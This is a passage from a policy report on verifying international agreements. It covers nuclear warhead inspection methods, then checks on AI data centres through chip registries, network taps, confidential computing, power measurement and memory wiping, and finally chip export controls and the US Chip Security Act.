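A dishonest host could prepare a preload of 400 for detector C to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors goes with the template and which with the object under test. If the host has prepared a different set for each, there is an even chance of a mismatch, which would show up in the totals. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A mismatch would also reveal part of the picture the host wanted to hide, which further discourages cheating.

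All this depends on having a genuine template. Inspectors could choose one from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm those missiles with dummies, but they would then have to keep it sealed and in sight until the comparison was over.

### The laboratory test

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead and hid them under an aluminium hood. Seven glass tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets stood behind the hood. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so the tubes count neutrons without any electronics that either side could rig.

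The researchers preloaded the tubes to match one pattern of cubes, then tested that pattern and four altered ones. They ran each test ten times and added up the bubbles, with an expected total of 1,191 per tube.

| Object under the hood | Chance that a matching object would deviate this much |
|---|---|
| Same pattern | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
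| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method caught three of the four fakes beyond reasonable doubt. Whether it catches the fourth, an aluminium cube, depends on the rule the two sides adopt. If they reject any object with less than a 5% chance of being a match, the cube fails, but so does one genuine object in twenty. If they set the limit at 1%, the cube passes. Repeated tests or longer exposures would better distinguish the cube from genuine objects.

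Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds that a host would escape detection if it presented nine fakes alongside one genuine template, with preloads to match. If a mismatched object has a 10% chance of passing, the host escapes detection 19% of the time. That risk of being caught might be enough to deter cheating, and more rounds would increase it.

The experiment shows that the physics works for simple objects. It used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. In real use, any errors in the host's preloads would recur with every warhead. Over many inspections, these errors could leak some information unless the host first measured its template very precisely.

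### Inspecting an AI data centre

Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose similar visits for AI in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Each country would declare the data centres that hold its AI chips and keep a registry of every chip's location and owner. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample, and leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the START inspections and argues that governments could begin almost immediately with existing technology.

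The outside estimate of computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger site had a fourfold range. Inspectors could do much better in a day. If 1% of the declared chips had gone to a secret site, a random check of 300 registry entries would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. This check would not reveal chips that were never registered, so inspectors would also have to pick racks at random and compare the serial numbers with the registry.

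A host could also leave dummies in the racks and use the real chips elsewhere. Inspectors could expose a crude dummy by running a short test program on a sampled chip. They could also compare the chip with one bought on the open market, since a genuine chip is far easier to obtain than a genuine warhead. But a subtle change to the circuits would be hard to find, for the same reason that digital information barriers are hard to trust.

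Inspectors can use seals and cameras to monitor the site between visits. A broken seal shows that someone opened a rack but not why, and a technician might only have been replacing a faulty part. A camera could be fixed at an angle that shows whether chips leave the room but not what is on the engineers' screens.

An accurate chip count also lets inspectors calculate the most computing the site could have done. If each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ in a month. A site of that size would need about ten months to reach the threshold in an agreement that requires declaring training runs above 10²⁶ calculations.

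| Claim about a declared site | What inspectors could establish |
|---|---|
| It holds the declared number and type of chips | Yes, with a large enough sample |
| No chips have left since the last visit | Yes, if the seals and cameras are intact |
| Nobody has altered the chips | Only for visible changes or ones that affect a test |
| It cannot have exceeded a certain amount of computing | Yes, from the count and the time elapsed |
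| It has not carried out a forbidden training run | Only if it has too few chips for one |
| No model has left the site | No |
| The country has no other site | No |

Getting inspectors in may be harder than any of this. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement and acknowledge that the access they want would be hard to get. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory anytime soon. Its judgement concerns nuclear weapons, but the United States has even less experience of mutual inspections with China than with Russia.

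### How far the comparison with warheads holds

Chips can be counted, as warheads can, but there are millions of them, and nobody has kept track of where they all went. New ones are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced types. A registry that recorded chips as they left the factory could be fairly complete for those made from now on, but its coverage of older chips would remain incomplete for years.

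The comparison is weaker for limits on how chips are used. Under New START, one warhead too many was a breach whatever its owner meant to do with it. A chip is legal to own, and most chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a new model. Freezing the site would not help much, because an operator can stop a training run in seconds when inspectors name the site and resume it after they leave, while a crew needs hours to remove a warhead. Cameras would show the same racks whether or not the chips had been training a model, so inspectors would also need trustworthy records of what the chips had computed.

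Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to answer part of this question through physical inspection. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering a customer requires sending only a little text. A data centre could wire its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check and seal the wiring without seeing any software. The groups could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at training a large model together. This seems the most promising idea for physical inspection, although the host would have to rebuild its network, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit on training.

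New START was also easier to verify because deployed warheads sit on missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide. Chips can run almost anywhere with power and cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach that limit. But a hundred hidden groups of 16 could reach it in 18 days if they could work together efficiently, and inspections of declared sites would not find them.

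Finally, an inspector can notice that a warhead is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. If inspectors had found a surplus warhead in Russia, the Russians could have dismantled it in front of them, but inspectors who found a forbidden model in a data centre and watched the host delete it would still not know whether the host had kept a copy.

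## Checking how AI computers are used without seeing the data

Counting the chips in a data centre shows how much computing it could have done, but a verifier needs records of the work to find out what it did. The operator will not want to hand those over, because they contain customers' questions, trade secrets and sometimes the model itself. Researchers have proposed that the operator keep the records but lock each one against later changes as it is made. A verifier could then pick some at random and have them checked in a sealed facility. Parts of this scheme work in laboratories, but no rival states have tried it on each other.

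### Fixing a record without revealing it

The scheme depends on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, typically 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code, or to make a second file with the same code.

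A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes a record at a given time without revealing it, so that others can detect later changes. For example, a company may want to prove in December that it made a certain prediction in January, while keeping it secret until then. In January it publishes a hash, which is a short code computed from the prediction, and in December it publishes the prediction itself. Anyone can then hash the prediction and check that the two codes match.

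Easily guessed records need extra protection. If the prediction could only be "yes" or "no", a rival could hash both words and see which code matched. The company would therefore add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and reveal the number along with the prediction.

An operator can commit to a false record as easily as a true one. A verifier therefore needs hashes of the real data, taken as they pass through the cables, and some way to test whether those data match the operator's record.

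### One question from the cable to the sealed facility

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, describes how the parts of a verification system could work together. Suppose a Chinese data centre is the prover, the United States is the verifier, and a customer sends a question to a chatbot.

1. The question arrives over a fibre-optic cable. A network tap, a device attached to the cable, copies the data, computes a hash and sends only the hash to the American side.
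2. The data centre's chips produce an answer, and a tap hashes that too on its way out.
3. The Chinese operator stores the question, the answer and whatever else it would need to repeat the calculation, such as the version of the model. It also gives the Americans a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
4. Later, the Americans pick some of the hashes at random. The operator has to take the matching data to a sealed facility, which has no connection to the outside world.
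5. Computers there hash the data again to confirm that nobody has changed them. They then run the declared model on the stored question and compare its answer with the stored one.
6. The facility releases a result in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "the records match the declared model". Everything else stays inside.

The same facility could check whether the model was on an approved list, or whether the customer was using it for something forbidden. The MIRI draft treats forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to catch. It also argues that totals, such as the share of computing used for training, give little information about compliance with such rules, so it proposes that the taps capture evidence of every calculation.

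The verifier may also need to keep its tests secret. Harack points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A prover who saw the test in advance could also train the model to pass it. The sealed facility would therefore have to hide the test from the prover as well as the data from the verifier.

### How many records to check

Rerunning every calculation would require a second data centre as large as the first. Random sampling makes the job much smaller. Let *p* be the share of records that the operator has misreported, and *k* the number that the verifier checks. Each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest record, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

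1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%.

| Share of records misreported | Chance of detection with 3,200 checks | Checks needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | About 320 |
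| 0.1% | 96% | About 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | About 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | About 320,000 |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, as long as that total is large. For example, 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will pick, and that failing to produce one counts against the operator. It also assumes that the facility recognises every false record it examines. If it recognised only half of them, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 96% to 80%. Above all, the taps must have recorded everything, because the verifier can only pick from the records that exist.

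Sampling is good at finding violations that involve many records, such as a large training run, but poor at finding rare ones. If one answer in a million helped somebody build a weapon, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of including such an answer.

### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips do huge numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next. Rerunning the same computation may therefore give a slightly different result, even if nobody cheated.

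If the verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest operator can hide some information in the answers that leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the limit at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Even so, it is by far the largest leak remaining in their design.

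The remedy is to make reruns exact. In many systems, models already give identical answers when the type of chip, the software and the grouping of customers' requests are the same. In April 2026, DeepSeek released software that makes reruns of a large commercial model exact with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record all these conditions, and the sealed facility would have to reproduce them.

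In the comments on the MIRI draft, one reader objected that requiring exact repeatability in every training run would slow most work, honest or not, and drive serious projects to unmonitored hardware. The reply was that identical results are already normal under fixed conditions. This answers the objection better for chatbots than for training, because researchers keep changing their training software.

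Faults can also cause mismatches. If a hardware error kept one honest record in 10,000 from matching, 3,200 checks would have a 27% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but the operator would have little reason to comply if the verifier accepted every excuse. The MIRI draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures, continuing until they know whether a mismatch came from an error or from cheating.

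### Chips that neither side can trust

A network tap needs a chip to compute the hashes. As with the digital instruments for checking warheads, the verifier fears that the chip will give false readings, and the prover fears that it will leak information. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A flaw in the silicon also cannot be patched after installation. The MIRI draft therefore says each country should distrust any processor it did not make, even after inspecting it.

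In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a gateway that doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Each side supplies its own chips and watches what the other's chips send out. They watch through passive optical splitters, glass components that divide a beam of light so the same signal travels down two fibres. A splitter has no software or circuits, so both sides can inspect it.

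In the Chinese data centre, an American chip would compute the hashes and send them out over a single fibre. A splitter would give the Chinese operator a copy of everything the fibre carries. The operator has the original data, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the American chip is sending the correct ones and nothing else. A Chinese device would also release the hashes on a regular schedule, to stop the American chip from signalling through their timing. Another splitter would let the Americans check that the Chinese device had not changed the hashes.

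The gateway also needs random numbers, because network messages contain some values that outsiders must not be able to guess. If either side chose these values alone, it could use them to send hidden messages. So each side picks a number, commits to it with a hash, and then reveals it. The gateway then combines the two numbers. For example, if China picks 0110 and the United States picks 1011, the gateway writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and gets 1101. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot control the result.

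The gateway addresses the chip problem, but it shifts much of the burden to physical security. It must be the only way for information to leave the building, so somebody has to monitor the site for other cables and transmitters. The gateway also records only what crosses the site's boundary, so a hidden job whose results stayed inside would leave little trace in its records. Extra taps between the chips could help, but Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between racks misses traffic inside each rack.

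The gateway is still a design. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The individual parts already work at higher speeds, and the researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

The sealed facility has a harder version of the same problem, because it needs powerful chips to rerun a model. The MIRI draft proposes letting untrusted chips do the heavy calculations while cut off from the outside. Much simpler devices would compare the results and control what leaves. Each side would rely on the devices it had made, and several machines from different sources would repeat the work so their results could be compared.

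Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the warhead test in the previous section, may eventually let the operator prove without a sealed facility that a calculation was correct. But some checks depend on outside judgement, such as an expert's decision about whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can keep the data secret in every case of this kind.

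The proof by Chiesa and colleagues uses a huge table of random zeros and ones, in which the prover claims to know a row of all zeros. A cheating prover could pretend that some row was all zeros and send the same messages as an honest one. The verifier can tell them apart only by looking at the row in the real table, which reveals the secret. They also found a workaround. If the expert digitally signs each judgement, the operator can prove that it has a valid signature without revealing the data to the verifier. However, the expert still sees the data, and both sides have to trust that person.

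### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is already on the market and needs no special gateway. A chip encrypts data and code and isolates them from the rest of the machine while it works on them. It also uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of what software is running. A customer checks the signature through a service run by a company such as Nvidia or Microsoft, and sends data only if the software is what the customer expected. Anthropic is developing a version for chatbots, in which only servers that pass a check of their trustworthiness can read customers' data.

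Everyone involved has to trust the chip makers. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) sums this up as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", after Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, the heads of Nvidia and AMD. Its demonstration also required trust in Microsoft, because it ran on a Microsoft cloud service with closed-source code. A Chinese ministry probably would not accept that, though an American company might.

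Still, confidential computing can help organisations that distrust each other only moderately. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. To test a company's model, normally either the evaluator has to see the model or the company has to see the test questions. The pilot tried out a way to avoid both.

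The trial used GPT-2, a small public model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's confidential test. Each organisation kept its material on its own server and supplied a fake version in the same format, so that a researcher could use the fakes to write the test program. Both organisations then read and approved the code. The model and questions travelled encrypted to an Nvidia H100 chip in a Microsoft data centre, which ran the test and sent the results only to the researcher.

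The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Agreeing on what to run took most of the time, even though the test was tiny and the partners were friendly. The pilot showed that two organisations could approve and run a joint test this way, but nobody attacked the system, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture.

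Harack writes that organisations could apply this approach on a large scale today. Trask and colleagues are more cautious because linking many protected chips would create new ways for information to leak.

In August 2026, AVERI, an American non-profit that audits AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's internal numbers, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the main benefit is stopping a developer from preparing its model for the test.

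The test ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the protection to stop Google from accessing machines it owned. Relying on it was reasonable for a commercial model and a partner with a reputation to lose. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

A confidential test shows how one copy of a model performs, but a company could test one model and sell another. To make such a swap detectable, the company could commit to a hash of the tested model. A verifier could later check that the models running in the company's data centres had the same hash.

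### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six ways to check large-scale computing, which it defines as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and looks for methods that could work even against a state determined to cheat.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a trace of their own activity for confidential analysis | Requires trust in suppliers, and some chips may need replacing |
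| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare them with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate the total computing, and reruns check that declared work accounts for it | Nobody has solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
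| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal violations | Adversarial, and hard for others to check |

A complete layer has to show (1) whether the operator produced its models and answers in the way it declared, (2) whether those models and answers have the properties that the rules require, (3) whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at known sites, and (4) whether there are any secret sites. The gateway helps mainly with the first and third. Spies may be more useful for finding secret sites.

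Each layer is meant to give evidence of compliance on its own, so that if one failed, the others would still work. The three that rely on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology. The authors expect the other three to remain vulnerable until much more research and testing is done.

Calling the technical layers "largely independent" may slightly overstate their independence. Network taps and physical sensors would both depend on trusted computers to analyse their evidence and on guards to protect the equipment. If someone compromised those computers, both layers could fail together, though the human layers don't share that weakness.

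### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter looks attractive as a sensor because every calculation uses energy and the meter can stay separate from the operator's chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much hidden computing a power reading could rule out if the operator was trying to deceive the verifier (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). They measured Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

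Some calculations use much more energy than others, depending on how precisely the chip represents numbers, the numbers themselves and the chip's settings. The same energy reading could therefore come from a small number of energy-intensive calculations or a larger number of less intensive ones.

Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden work that the reading cannot exclude. They measure it as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period at full speed, using the number format that the operator declared. In the worst case, β is 1.16, so over a 30-day month the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to about 35 days at full speed in that format.

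A figure above 1 looks impossible, but the hidden work could use a simpler number format, which this chip processes twice as fast. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. Hidden work must then stay within two limits:

energy: 2.14*h* + 0.26

time: 2(1 − *h*).

The 2.14 comes from uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses. Each declared operation could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a range of 1.09, and a hidden operation could use as little as 0.51, so the ratio is 1.09 / 0.51. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws without doing any calculations. More declared work makes extra energy use easier to hide but leaves less time for anything else. The two limits are equal, at about 1.16, when *h* is about 0.42.

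The upper bound of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. In a direct test, the researchers got an honest run and a dishonest one to use the same total energy, even though the dishonest run included hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

The ceiling falls if the verifier knows more. Each row in this table keeps the conditions above it and adds another.

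| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden work possible in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| The energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 | 35 days at full speed |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it under the same conditions | 0.34 | 10 days |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two kinds of AI calculation the researchers measured | 0.071 | 2 days |
| The chip stayed in use throughout | 0.059 | Just under 2 days |

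β falls to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing clock speed is ready to deploy. Without that knowledge, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1. The two lowest figures also depend on assumptions about what a cheater would want to compute.

The study measured energy use with the chip's own sensor, but a verifier would use an outside meter. That meter would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which would add uncertainty. The study also doesn't extend its result from one chip to a whole site. A power meter can probably support other evidence but not verify a treaty by itself.

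### The first test racks

Two companies are trying to turn these ideas into working equipment. One of them, Amodo Design, is assembling a pilot with network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It has also published tests of memory wiping in *Memory Wipes*.

Wiping a machine's memory helps expose hidden work because a secret job has to keep its data somewhere. The verifier sends a starting value, and the prover's machine uses it to generate enough random-looking numbers to fill its whole memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, which leaves almost no space for anything else.

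Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. It wiped more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached drive. On the H200 machine, an early version would have taken about 61 hours to wipe 130 gigabytes. Splitting the memory into pieces made wiping much faster. From these tests, Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes.

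Including the tray's disks raises the estimate to about 24 hours. In the tests, a one-terabyte drive took an hour and 35 minutes to fill, and a tray can have fifteen times as much storage. No operator would want to stop its chips for a day at every check, so Amodo is looking at wiping disks in parallel or keeping them separate from the chips. Amodo corrected its earlier figures to these after finding that it had left out part of a security requirement.

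The second project focuses more on attack. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with a total of 16 H100 chips, inside a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded on them. Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute decides how to attack it and doesn't show Lucid the test plan in advance. The results will be published even if they are bad.

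The 18-month plan sets targets, but Lucid's account does not yet report results. The system should estimate computing from power use to within 10% on standard tests, and detect unauthorized movement of the chips and network traffic above an agreed limit. The A100 study suggests that a meter accurate to within 10% on standard tests could still miss far more when an operator is trying to fool it.

Lucid says that its system will not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also relays Amodo's assessment that, across the field, the algorithms have made good progress but the security of the rerun computers, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites are behind schedule. Attack tests on reruns had not begun.

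| Method | Stage reached | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use | The German stock exchange uses them, but no AI agreement does |
| Confidential computing | In commercial use | Tests between cooperating organisations, including one with real secrets |
| Memory wiping | Laboratory | Tests on a Raspberry Pi and H200 chips |
| Power measurement | Laboratory | Measurements on A100 chips |
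| Random reruns in a sealed facility | Design, with a pilot of the reruns under way | Exact reruns are possible under fixed conditions |
| Gateway without a jointly trusted processor | Design | A slow software simulation |
| A combined system under independent attack | Under construction | Lucid's plan and targets |

### Which agreements could use these tools

Harack thinks existing hardware is good enough to start checking commercial models. Confidential computing could let a regulator check that a developer's training data contain no dangerous knowledge. It could also let customers confirm which model is answering them, or give outside auditors deeper access than the question-and-answer access most get now.

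Verifying agreements between great powers would require methods that still need to be developed. In Harack's examples, a country would have to prove that its civilian computers are not doing military work, or that it is not building a forbidden kind of AI, such as a superintelligence. Both proofs would involve secrets that a state would not trust to an ordinary commercial chip. Harack proposes combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

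In the report led by Harack, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. The tools described here are designed for large buildings with a limited number of cables and a guarded perimeter. A drone has neither, and a military would be very unlikely to let a rival attach a recording device to one.

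## Export controls as checks and as signals

A company that wants to buy a rival country's chips can less easily refuse inspection than an army can. The exporting government can make checks a condition of the sale and block further sales if the buyer turns inspectors away. Export controls also affect what the buyer's government believes about the exporting government's intentions, because a ban meant to keep chips from an army looks much like one meant to hold back a whole economy.

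### Licences, declarations and visits

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer. Suppose an American company wants to sell 1,000 restricted chips to a hospital group in Malaysia. It applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls. The application includes an end-use declaration, in which the buyer states who will use the chips, where and for what. BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions such as a ban on resale.

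A smuggler can sign a false declaration. BIS can test a declaration with an end-use check, a visit to find out whether a controlled product is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. Officials may go before the sale, to see whether the buyer exists and has somewhere to put the chips, or after delivery, to compare serial numbers with the shipping records. Exporters also make their own visits. Whoever visits after delivery learns where the chips were that day, but little about what they had been computing.

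BIS makes few site checks relative to the number of licences it grants. In 2024, it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In China, it averaged about 55 checks a year between 2016 and 2021, against roughly 4,000 approved licences a year, or about one check for every 73 licences, according to a congressional review published in 2023. BIS picks sites where it suspects trouble, so the buyers it suspected were more likely to be checked, but most buyers could expect never to be.

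### When the host government refuses

Under a 2004 understanding, BIS can visit a Chinese factory only when China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visit and sends its own officials along. By 2022 the visits had stalled, and in October of that year BIS set deadlines. If a foreign government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith it could not confirm. Once the company is listed, exporters can no longer use licence exemptions to supply it and must obtain an extra statement from it. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a company on that list almost any product covered by American export controls, and BIS usually refuses.

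On the day it announced the policy, BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List. In December it took 25 Chinese organisations off the list after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing visits. It removed another 27 Chinese organisations in August 2023.

The threat of losing supplies therefore seems to have secured visits that ordinary requests had not. It is less certain how much the visits revealed. The ministry knew about each one in advance, which gives a dishonest company time to hide evidence, and a company that expected to fail had good reason to hope that the ministry would keep stalling. The number of successful checks is therefore not a fair measure of how many Chinese buyers keep their word.

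The policy can also punish a company for its government's decision. A refusal to allow inspections is poor evidence of guilt, as Coe and Vaynman showed with their model of arms inspections, and being on the Unverified List does not imply guilt. But BIS can stop exports to a company simply because it cannot check them, which gives honest companies a reason to press their own ministry to let the inspectors in.

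### Locating a chip by timing a signal

A chip can help prove its location without an inspector visiting. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, and the landmark records how long this took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no further from the landmark than

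200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km.

Winding cables and slow equipment add delay, so the real distance is usually much shorter than the limit. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but making it seem nearer is much harder because that would require a faster signal. Radio and some newer fibres carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

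A reply within 10 milliseconds is enough for a landmark in Singapore to rule out mainland China. Hainan, an island in China's far south, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through ordinary fibre and at least 13 by radio. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is only about 130 km away. That landmark would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, which is possible only if the chip is close by.

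The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip. A small computer next to the landmark could then answer in the chip's place while the chip was used in Shenzhen. The method also can't show why a chip has stopped replying. The chip may be in China, or it may be broken, in storage, or in a hospital that keeps its machines off the internet, so someone would have to check in person.

Timing also doesn't identify the user. A company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and the chip will respond to the landmark just as it would if a Malaysian hospital were using it.

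### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some check of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered a version of the act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

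Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-centre chip that a company exports. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Commerce could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, a statement from an American company that it still controls all the chips, signal timing through a landmark, or some other method it finds convincing, so the mechanism need not be inside the chip. Commerce could also ask for more where it thinks diversion is more likely.

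The text would not let Commerce use the act to demand a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a device that stops a chip working outside an approved area. It also exempts chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if they burdened American competitiveness too much, but it would first have to send Congress a detailed explanation with figures.

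Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A buyer who knows the date can bring the chips back for the day. To prevent similar preparation, New START inspectors named a base only after they had landed in the country. Rehman, who has no legal training, also considers the timetable too slow. The original bill of May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to impose the basic requirement, and the committee's version gave it a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the act passes.

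Huizenga's text is softer than the committee's in two other ways. The committee wanted the mechanism to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's text requires this only so far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations. The committee's version also required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed in place, while Huizenga's lets Commerce decide whether to include that duty in its rule. Making these reports optional weakens the act more than the slower deadlines do, since an unexplained failure to confirm a chip's location is the main warning that a location check can give.

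By 9 December, the defence bill before Congress included language from the act and from two other bills on chips and chipmaking machines, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Criticism of Nvidia at a Senate hearing the week before had helped persuade lawmakers to back the package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law in some form.

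The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the claim being true, and Nvidia never put it in writing.

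Nvidia's later conduct supports him. On 30 November, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

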